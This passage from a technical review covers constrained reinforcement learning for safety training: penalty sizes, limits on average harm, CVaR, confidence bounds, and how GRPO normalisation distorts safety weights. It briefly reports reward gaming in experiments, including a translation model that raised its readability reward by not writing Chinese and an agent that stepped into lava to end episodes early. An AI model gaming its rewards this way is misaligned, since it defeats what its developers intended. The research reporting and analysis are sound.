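In theory, any penalty above the threshold is enough, but during training a large one can slow learning and make the agent overly cautious. When Thomas and colleagues raised the penalty C, their robots failed less often but took longer to earn high rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small grid where an agent had to walk around lava. Large penalties delayed learning, while small ones let the agent step into the lava to end the episode early.

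The proof by Massiani and colleagues treats the value of each state separately, so a penalty for failing doesn't affect the estimated value of safe states. But a neural network shares its parameters across all states, so a huge penalty for one state can distort its value estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network is used, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

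A hinge penalty has a similar problem. Suppose the disk agent starts with Cautious, mixes in Bold, and changes Bold's share at each update by 0.01 times the slope of its objective. Within the limit, the share rises by 0.06 per update. At a weight of 40, it falls by 0.02 per update above the limit, so it settles into small swings around one half. Harm averages 0.106 and task reward averages 7.2. At a weight of 400, the first update above the limit would cut the share by 0.74, so the share drops to zero and has to rise again. Harm then averages 0.054 and task reward averages only 5.6, although both weights have the same best policy. Smaller updates would fix this but slow training.

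Guarding against the worst case can also hurt performance. The full guarantee from Thomas and colleagues requires the agent to plan for the worst next state among those its models predict. In their experiments, they averaged over the models instead because this worked better. They suspect that planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes the same difficulty in existing methods for strict safety limits, which tend to either break the limits or stay within them but do very little of the task.

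## What does a limit on average harm leave unprotected?

Most constrained methods limit average harm because strict limits on every episode are hard to train against. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 prompts, and each answer gets a harm score that is above zero exactly when the answer is unsafe. If 900 answers score −1 and 100 score +5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is unsafe.

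Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They tested for it on a model whose average harm score was already below zero but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Further training with a limit on the average score made the model no safer, because it already met the limit.

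The disk company's costs of 0 and 1 prevent such offsetting, but the risk can still be uneven. The half-and-half mixture of Bold and Cautious meets the limit of 0.10, yet every Bold episode carries a risk of 0.20. If the company always used Bold on the designers' disk and Cautious on the lawyers', and each disk had the same number of episodes, the average would stay at 0.10 but the designers would bear all the risk.

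### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer in Safe RLHF to cost zero or less, but they trained on a looser problem:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

Safe RLHF uses the margin d to control how often the model gives harmful answers, but only indirectly, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. After three rounds of training, annotators judged 2.45% of answers harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model. But when Peng and colleagues scored a released Safe RLHF model on a set of test prompts, 9.4% of its answers had costs above zero even though its average cost was −12.50.

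Limiting average harm instead of the harm in every answer made training much easier. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven kinds of safety limit in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They say limits on the average are popular because average harm has the same form as average reward, so a Lagrangian method can combine the two.

It is harder to limit the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode, which Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) study in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Standard algorithms must calculate how a small change in the policy affects that probability. Researchers had no ready formula for this, so they limited average harm instead.

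A tight enough limit on average harm can replace a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the designer wants at most 5% of episodes to include an unsafe step. Every failed episode has at least one unsafe step, so limiting the average to 0.05 unsafe steps per episode is sufficient. But that limit may be far too strict. If a failed episode typically has 50 unsafe steps, it allows only one failure in 1,000 episodes instead of one in 20. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain derive a formula for training on the probability directly, which avoids this extra strictness.

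For a model that gives single answers, assigning a cost of 0 to safe answers and 1 to unsafe ones would let a limit on average cost directly limit the share of unsafe answers. But the cost would stay at 1 if an unsafe answer became less harmful without becoming safe. Dai and colleagues rely on the graded cost to guide training toward less harmful answers.

### Penalising unsafe answers only

Peng and colleagues keep the graded cost but stop safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), maximises

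average of R − λ × average of max(0, C) − β × KL

In the example with 1,000 prompts, the average of max(0, C) is 0.5, so the 900 safe answers no longer offset the other 100. In each batch, the algorithm uses safe answers to train the model only for helpfulness, and unsafe ones to train it for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight λ rises whenever the batch contains an unsafe answer, and it never falls.

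Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a limit on every answer if λ can grow forever. Any chance of an unsafe answer then makes the penalty unlimited. However, a language model that samples its words gives nearly every text some probability, so in practice no policy avoids the penalty. The algorithm also caps λ to keep training manageable. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO applies a fixed penalty to unsafe answers, and the equivalence no longer holds.

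It still did better than Safe RLHF in these results. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model and GPT-4 each judged safe, on different sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

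RePO also slightly raised the average helpfulness score of both starting models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The cost model that produced the first set of figures also guided the training, so GPT-4's judgements are the better check. By that measure, RePO made answers much safer, but more than a quarter of them were still unsafe.

### Being confident about the average

A developer can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by setting aside some prompts for a final test. They run the trained model on those prompts and calculate

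upper bound = sample average + t × (standard deviation) / √n

where n is the number of test prompts and t depends on the required confidence. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If the upper bound is within the limit, the developer gets the model. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to an earlier model. The chance that the algorithm returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is then at most 10%.

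This gives no protection against compensation. In the 1,000-prompt example, the costs have a standard deviation of 1.8, so the upper bound on the average cost is −0.4 + 0.07 = −0.33. The model passes, and a larger sample would only make the developer more confident in it.

The training stage is stricter than the final test. It limits the average cost plus K times the standard deviation, with K large enough to make passing the test likely. With batches of 64 answers and the paper's preferred settings, K would be about 0.73 in this example. The limited quantity would then be −0.4 + 0.73 × 1.8, or about 0.9, so training would discourage uneven costs that would pass the final test.

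Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. Their limit of 0 therefore doesn't separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and their guarantee covers only the average learned score.

In 30 trials with a small model, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. Another experiment compared it with Safe RLHF by training one model with each method at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF broke the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and judged the new method's answer more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. The extra caution did not seem to reduce helpfulness, since GPT-4 also preferred the new method for helpfulness, by 55 to 30.

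### Limiting the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst outcomes. For the worst share α of costs, it equals the smallest value that

t + (average of max(0, C − t)) / α

can take for any number t. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the worst 20% of answers consist of 100 that cost +5 and 100 that cost −1. Their average is +2, so the model fails a limit of 0 on this measure.

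CVaR is most useful when harms differ in size. An agent that loses one file in every episode has the same average harm as one that loses a thousand files once in a thousand episodes. Over the worst 1% of episodes, however, the first agent loses an average of one file per episode and the second loses 100. If harm is always 0 or 1, a CVaR limit is just a stricter limit on average harm.

Some methods use CVaR as an objective instead of a limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that risk-averse RLHF maximises the average reward of the worst α-fraction of answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this approach avoided harmful text better than ordinary RLHF, with a marginal rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Such training improves the worst answers, but it doesn't set a limit on how harmful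 they can be.

Any method that focuses on the worst answers has few of them to learn from. A batch of 1,000 answers contains only ten from the worst 1%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a separate sampler to produce bad answers more often, so that training includes more of the rare failures the model should learn to avoid.

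### Comparing whole distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger condition, first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the new policy to be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost. The new policy's average cost, its CVaR and any other measure that weights costs by rank are then no worse than the reference policy's. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't change the comparison between the two policies, so the missing zero point matters less. But the reference policy has to be reasonably safe, because a policy can dominate a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

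The method, RAD, trains on a looser condition. It sorts each policy's costs from lowest to highest, compares the two lists position by position, and requires the new policy's costs to be lower by an average of at least κ, counting any increase as zero. With κ = 10, a policy could lower 90% of the costs by 12 and raise the highest 10% by 200, and it would still meet the condition with an improvement of 10.8, even though its average cost would rise by 9.2. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't prove dominance by itself, and say that the increases typically shrink towards zero as training settles.

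Several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model were trained to emphasise different parts of the cost distribution. The cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but lower worst costs, so a developer who compared only averages would have chosen the model with more unsafe answers. However, the CVaR version was less helpful.

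Four other versions, which weighted higher costs more heavily without ignoring the rest, gave 94 to 96% safe answers. The version that weighted all costs equally gave 92%, and one that focused on a single point in the distribution gave 88%, with large differences between runs. Neither did better than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. The gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

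### A multiplier for every example

A limit on average harm has a single multiplier, so it penalizes harm at the same rate on every prompt. Suppose a harmful answer earns 1 extra unit of reward on one prompt and 10 on another, and each answer does 1 unit of harm. A multiplier of 5 prevents the first harmful answer but not the second.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own limit and its own multiplier, which rises only while the model breaks that example's limit. The paper uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers instead of rewards. In its safety experiment, the model must refuse each unsafe prompt with at least one set probability and each safe prompt with at most another. Otherwise, it must stay close to a helpful but unsafe model.

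Over the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit and 0.32 under a fixed penalty. On another task, ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues tried stricter average limits and larger fixed penalties, but neither removed the large violations. The easy examples moved further inside the limit while the hard ones stayed outside it.

The safety model refused all the unsafe prompts in one test set, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by about 5%. Other methods that reached the same refusal rate lost about 9%. But a limit on every example can let one mislabelled prompt distort training, so Hounie and colleagues also tried letting the algorithm loosen individual limits, with a penalty for doing so. The model then stayed closer to the original model, but the share of harmless answers on a second test set fell from 96% to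 77%, and to 60% with a smaller penalty.

Each multiplier belongs to a training example, so a new prompt doesn't have one. The improvement carried over to the test examples, but Hounie and colleagues do not prove how far it will extend to other new prompts.

### Staying safe during training

All these methods may produce unsafe policies before training ends. Wachi and colleagues list no guarantee of safety during training for CPO, RCPO or PID control. Most of the methods they list for limiting harm at every step do have such a guarantee.

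Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep every policy feasible, including the slightly altered copies that their algorithm runs to find improvements. They use a log barrier, which adds a term that falls without limit as the policy approaches the safety limit:

average task reward + η × log(limit − average harm)

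With η = 0.3, the disk agent would use Bold in 45% of episodes. Harm would be 0.09 and task reward 6.7, slightly below the best feasible reward of 7. The agent can start with Cautious and move toward this mixture without exceeding the harm limit. To allow for errors in human judgement, the algorithm works from a low estimate of the remaining slack and uses at most half of it in one update.

In a language-model experiment, one method produced no policies that broke the limit, while a multiplier method by Liu, Kline and Wei broke it in 43.5% of its updates. The multiplier method ended with a higher helpfulness score, 2.94 against 2.74, and its policies that stayed within the limit averaged 2.86. A developer who trains in private and can reliably identify those policies may therefore prefer the multiplier method.

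The log-barrier method also needs a starting policy that is known to be safe and a very large amount of feedback. Each update in the experiment used about half a million simulated judgements, even though it trained only eight parameters. In theory, halving the allowed error can multiply the number of judgements needed by more than 250. The limit still applies to each policy's average harm, so safe answers can offset unsafe ones throughout training.

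### New prompts and rare harms

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues point out that their guarantee assumes users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to half of the prompts of one kind and never otherwise. If that kind makes up 1% of the test prompts, the model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time. If attackers discover this and raise the share to 40%, the rate becomes 20%, although the model hasn't changed. Limits on the worst answers or on every training example have the same weakness, because they apply only to the prompts that the developer collected.

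A harm can also be too rare to appear in the sample. If each trial independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 3/n (the rule of three). The high-confidence method never failed in 30 trials, but that is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, which is the rate its guarantee allows.

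That method's upper-bound formula fails in this situation. If harm is 0 or 1 and the sample contains none, the sample average and standard deviation are both zero, so the bound is zero however few prompts the developer tested. The formula assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for very rare events. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not require this assumption. For 1,000 harmless trials, it gives an upper bound of 3.9% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% from the rule of three.

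Even the rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every harm. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes a single test of a single model. A model that causes harm in 0.3% of trials has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without causing any, but if a developer tests ten such models, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%.

If the disk company tests its agent on 1,000 disks and no colleague loses a needed file, the true rate of harmful deletions could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a harmful deletion.

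## What does group normalisation do to the weights in language-model training?

The earlier examples assumed that training applies a weight or multiplier exactly as written. Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales rewards before using them. This rescaling can cancel a large safety weight or make a tiny one strong.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

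*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a reward function scores them. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation (σ below) measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The group's mean reward replaces a critic's prediction, so the developer doesn't have to train a second large network. The KL penalty stays outside this calculation, so GRPO doesn't rescale it.

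Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each harmful answer has a cost of 1. Subtracting the mean cost and dividing by the standard deviation gives these values.

| Harmful answers among eight | Standardised cost of a harmful answer | Standardised cost of a harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

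Group normalisation makes a harmful answer count for more when it is rare in its group. *TRiMS* (2026) shows that the squares of the normalised scores add up to the group size whenever a group contains both harmful and harmless answers. A group of eight with one harmful answer therefore produces as much total signal as a group of eight with four.

If all eight answers are harmful, they all have the average cost, and the model learns nothing about harm from that prompt. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising, because it responds to average cost, but this would have no effect for that prompt because the normalised costs it multiplies are zero.

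### A multiplier that cancels out

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that handles images and text to decline harmful requests. On these requests, the basic reward was 1 − p, where p is a scorer's estimate of the probability that the answer gives real help. A multiplier λ subtracted a further λp:

reward = 1 − (1 + λ) × p

Raising the multiplier λ multiplies all the differences between rewards in a group by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that factor. A multiplier of 1,000 therefore gives the same advantages as a multiplier of zero. In Han's three runs with standard GRPO, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. The trained models gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% when Han used no multiplier.

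### The weight that training applies

Most safety training also has a task reward, so the multiplier doesn't cancel completely. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out what happens instead. Suppose a developer adds the task reward R and several costs C₁, C₂ and so on into one sum:

S = λ_R × R − λ₁ × C₁ − λ₂ × C₂ − …

Let Z_R, Z₁ and so on be the same quantities after subtracting each one's group mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. If GRPO normalises the sum S, the advantage is

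(λ_R σ_R / σ_S) × Z_R − (λ₁ σ₁ / σ_S) × Z₁ − (λ₂ σ₂ / σ_S) × Z₂ − …

A cost's effective weight is therefore its written weight times its spread, divided by the spread of the whole sum. Every multiplier affects the spread of the sum, so raising one changes the effective weights of all the other terms.

Suppose the disk agent attempts the same clean-up eight times. Four attempts free enough space and earn a task reward of 1, and the other four earn 0. One of the successful attempts also deletes a needed file, which incurs a cost of 1. The written weight on the task reward is always 1.

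| Written weight on harm | Effective weight on harm | Effective weight on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.16 |

Raising the written weight from 4 to 10 slightly lowers the effective weight on harm and cuts the effective weight on the task by more than half. Girgis and colleagues also derive how the policy update responds to a small increase in a multiplier λₖ:

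change in update = −Nₖ / σ_S + D × covariance(S, Cₖ) / σ_S³

Nₖ is the direction that would raise cost k, and D the direction that would raise the whole sum. The first term is the intended effect, and the second appears because changing λₖ also changes the spread of the sum.

GRPO preserves the written trade-off within one group, because it divides every answer's total by the same number. Combining groups distorts the trade-off. Suppose the written weights are 0.02 on the task and 0.98 on harm. On one prompt, all the answers are harmless and half complete the task. On another, all complete the task and half are harmful. After normalisation, the advantages are +1 and −1 on both prompts, so the task has as much influence as harm, even though its written weight is 49 times smaller.

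### Normalising first and adding afterwards

Girgis and colleagues' repair, Constrained GRPO, normalises each part separately and then applies the multipliers:

advantage = λ_R × Z_R − λ₁ × Z₁ − λ₂ × Z₂ − …

The advantages in the two-prompt example are then ±0.02 for the task and ±0.98 for harm, as the developer intended. In this method all the weights, including the one on the task, must add up to 1, so raising one still takes weight from the others, but the amount is known and doesn't depend on the spread of the sum.

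The repair also changes the objective, and Girgis and colleagues say that it doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The amount of task reward that one unit of harm offsets now varies between groups. With equal multipliers and half the attempts succeeding, a deletion offsets 1.5 units of task reward if it happens in one attempt out of eight, but only 1 unit if it happens in four of the eight. The multiplier can still adjust until average harm meets the limit. However, the proofs that this adjustment leads to the best feasible task reward apply to the original Lagrangian, so they don't carry over directly.

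### Testing the repair

Girgis and colleagues first trained an agent to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid where a fifth of the squares were lava. The agent also had a battery it could recharge by standing still. They limited both stepping on lava and running low on charge to a rate of 1%, and trained five agents with each method. When GRPO normalised the sum, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With the repair, the agents used more of the 1% allowance and learned more steadily.

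In a separate test with fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to make agents trained on the normalised sum avoid lava almost completely. A likely explanation, based on the effective-weight formula, is that when none of the eight attempts in a group reaches the goal, only the lava term varies, so its effective weight becomes 1 however small the written weight is. The repaired method responded more gradually to the lava weight, and its agents reached the goal more often.

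On a driving benchmark, the distortion made training less safe. A model with 3 billion parameters planned four seconds of driving at a time. Girgis and colleagues wanted it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. The table gives results on difficult test scenes. The percentages are for real scenes, and the overall score runs from 0 to 1.

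| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed weights, sum first | 88.7% | 64.3% | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed weights, normalise first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Multipliers, sum first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, normalise first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

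The fixed weights in the table put 80% of the total on staying in the drivable area and 5% on progress and comfort, but training on the normalised sum made the model leave the drivable area more often than before. When the sum used multipliers, the one for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model still stayed below the 99% target and kept making faster progress. This is probably the lava effect in reverse, since progress and comfort receive the full effective weight in any scene where all the plans stay on the road.

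With the repair, compliance with the drivable area improved within about 1,000 training steps. When collisions became more common around step 2,500, the multipliers shifted weight to preventing them. But this version still missed the 99% target for all three requirements on the real test scenes, though it reached 98.9% on driving direction. An older Lagrangian method with a critic avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of those scenes and scored higher on the synthetic scenes, at 0.536, but its car made less progress.

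The third experiment used school mathematics problems. The main reward favoured short answers, while the limits required correct answers, a set format and whole-number results. The repair raised the share of correct test answers at all three model sizes, from 64.0% to 71.2%, from 75.1% to 80.2% and from 73.1% to 88.7%. The largest model trained on the normalised sum had learned to write answers less than half as long, which lowered its accuracy. All the repaired models met their correctness targets of 75%, 90% and 95% in training but missed them on the test problems.

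*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same fix to train robot arms inside a learned video simulation. The share of tasks completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. The simulation and the safety predictor were also new, so the gain can't be credited to normalisation alone.

### The same problem without safety limits

Two other papers found that normalising the sum of several rewards causes problems when developers simply want several good qualities at once. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns a total of 0 and the other earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the better answer earns 2, so satisfying both requirements gains nothing over satisfying one. Normalising each reward separately before adding them doubles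 the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41.

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, five times with each method. Normalising each reward before adding them together raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. But the chosen weights still didn't reliably control how much each reward influenced training. In a mathematics experiment with a larger model, the reward for short answers was much easier to earn than the reward for correct ones. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better.

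*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are summed and then normalised, those with the largest spread dominate the result. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

In one experiment, a model translated English into Chinese and earned rewards for accuracy and readability. The readability reward varied more, and the model learned to raise it by not writing in Chinese. Before training, 14.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese. Standard GRPO raised this to 68.7%, while normalising each reward before combining them lowered it to 5.6%. With standard GRPO, a large penalty for writing in the wrong language cut the rate to 1.2%, but this worked because the developers knew exactly which fault to penalise.

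Ichihara and colleagues warn that weighting normalised rewards equally can be a problem when one matters more than another, and they give safety and style as an example. Normalisation puts the two on the same scale, but the developer still has to decide how much more safety should count.

### Rare harms still have little influence

Normalising a cost separately can't create a signal in groups where every answer is harmless. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, calculate how often a group contains both outcomes. If each answer is harmful with probability p and the group has G answers, the chance is

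1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers per group and a harm rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups provide a signal about harm. A task that the model completes half the time provides a signal in 99% of groups. With 64 answers per group, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, the figure for harm rises to 47%.

Zheng and colleagues show that, after separate normalisation, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which that reward varies. To compensate, they multiply the advantages of a rarely varying reward by the square root of the ratio of the largest share to its own, up to a cap. In the example with eight answers, the factor would be about 3.6. In tool-calling tests, this helped models learn a required format in 14 or 15 steps instead of 19, but the experiments didn't involve harm. Their main version strengthens only positive advantages, so if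 it were used for safety, it would increase the reward for the harmless answers in a mixed group but not the penalty for the harmful one.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

A developer who wants to keep the original objective can subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the division reweights the prompts, so standard GRPO generally doesn't follow the gradient of the average reward. Without the division, the developer's weights apply as written, but differences in scale between rewards remain. In Liu, Dong and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. The model trained without the division never learned the format, and none of its test outputs followed it.

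*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) keeps the division but adds a safety term afterwards, so the division doesn't rescale it. The method trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle whose battery had to finish a trip near a target charge. The controller sustained an average success rate of 75.4% on that requirement, compared with 27.4% for a Lagrangian method with a critic, though the two methods also differed in several other ways.

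Han tested both separate normalisation and leaving out the division, with limits of 10% on harmful answers and on refusals of harmless requests. Neither worked well at first because the scorer estimated the average refusal rate at 18% when it was really 2%, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less. Subtracting a group's mean removes this kind of constant error from the basic reward's advantages, but the multiplier's updates still depend on the gap between the faulty average and the limit.

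Han then used labelled answers to correct the scores that went into the multipliers and penalties. Harm on the test prompts fell from 7.6% to 4.8% with separate normalisation, and from 11.9% to 6.1% without the division. Standard GRPO with no limit already had a rate of 8.9%, below the 10% limit, but the limit applied to training prompts that Han had chosen for their difficulty. The safest version also refused 4% of 100 harmless requests that looked risky, up from 1.3% under standard GRPO.

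## What do direct comparisons of weights and constraints show?

When strong duality holds, the solution to a constrained problem also maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives, with the weight set to the best multiplier. A developer who tries enough fixed weights should therefore find a policy about as good as the constrained one, unless several policies tie for the highest weighted sum. Experiments can show how long that search takes and whether adjusting the multiplier during training brings the policy to the constraint's limit.

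### Safe RLHF and seven fixed weights

In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested both approaches on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, which they trained for three rounds. In each round, the current model answered prompts, annotators judged the answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before training the language model. From the second round on, they also attacked the model by hand and added prompts that had made it fail.

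The test prompts covered 14 categories of harm and included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. On these prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

The fall to 2.45% does not isolate the multiplier's effect, because each round also brought new prompts, new judgements and new models of reward and cost. Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with fixed weights. They trained the model on reward minus a fixed weight times cost, using weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and GPT-4 compared each result with the original model. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense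 of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did.

If training had found the best policy at every weight, the multiplier could not have beaten every fixed weight on the learned scores. It may have done better than the seven weights tested because they did not include values such as 1.5 or 3. It may also have helped that the multiplier changes during training. It is large while the model is unsafe and shrinks once the model meets the limit, which Dai and colleagues credit with preventing excessive caution. A developer could imitate this by lowering a weight on a schedule, but the test does not show whether that would work as well. GPT-4's judgements also differ from the learned scores, so the policy GPT-4 rates highest may not have the best learned scores.

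Two further tests suggest that the cost model mattered as much as the multiplier. When Dai and colleagues trained on a single overall preference, the model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Harmlessness also improved much less when they replaced the cost model with a safety classifier's raw output.

### Later tests of the same method

Several later methods, including RePO and the fixed hinge penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, did better than Safe RLHF in tests by their own developers.

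Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that take images as well as text. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare each one with its starting version on five test sets. Averaged over the test sets, the trained models won 67 to 71% of comparisons on safety and 67 to 75% on helpfulness. On the main test set, training one model on safety alone brought its safety win rate to 95.7%, against 57.9% for the constrained method. The lower figure is not in itself a failure, because a constrained method is designed only to meet the safety limit.

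The team also compared fixed weights with a moving multiplier on one of the three models, Qwen2-VL-7B. Results with a fixed weight depended heavily on its value, and extreme values could make the model produce gibberish. With a moving multiplier, the model won about 70% of comparisons on both qualities, whatever the multiplier's starting value. This result is weaker than the 2023 one because Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen fixed weight could also do well on both.

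The team also had to choose a cap for the multiplier, because ordinary updates could make the model collapse. The multiplier rose to the cap early in training and stayed there for a while, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. While it was at the cap, the method was training on a weighted sum whose weight the team had chosen.

Limiting a learned cost also requires enough data to learn that cost. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than guessing. The cost model needed 15,000 comparisons to reach 79.3%.

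### Twenty-five weights on simulated robots

Simulated robots allow a cleaner test because a program counts the harm and each run takes little enough compute to repeat. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, the suite of robot tasks that ROSARL later used. They found that simple Lagrangian methods performed competitively, but did not study how the results depended on the multiplier.

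Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, filled that gap with eight tasks from a successor, Safety Gymnasium. In four tasks, a robot must avoid certain areas or objects as it moves around a plane, and in the other four, it earns reward for moving fast but incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, repeating every run ten times. They then picked the best weight for each of two cost limits and compared it with two automatic methods, the ordinary multiplier update and the PID version. The study took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

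Eight tasks with two cost limits each give 16 settings. For each method, the table counts the settings where its average cost stayed within the limit, and the settings where it also earned the most reward among the methods that stayed within the limit.

| Method | Within the limit | Most reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen fixed weight | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
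| PID multiplier | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

In the remaining setting, all three methods exceeded the limit. The ordinary multiplier's four violations were at most 11% over. The PID version did worse on one navigation task, where its cost was 27.5 against a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID configuration, which adjusted the multiplier slowly. An excess of 17 added only 0.0017 to the multiplier's integral term at each update, so better tuning might have avoided the violation.

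The chosen fixed weights did poorly for a different reason. A small change in the weight could change the cost a lot, and results varied widely between runs. In one task with a cost limit of 25, the chosen weight gave an average cost of only 4.75. In another with a limit of 400, the average was 284 but the standard deviation across the ten runs was 428, so some runs must have exceeded the limit. Results from the automatic methods also varied considerably, and Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

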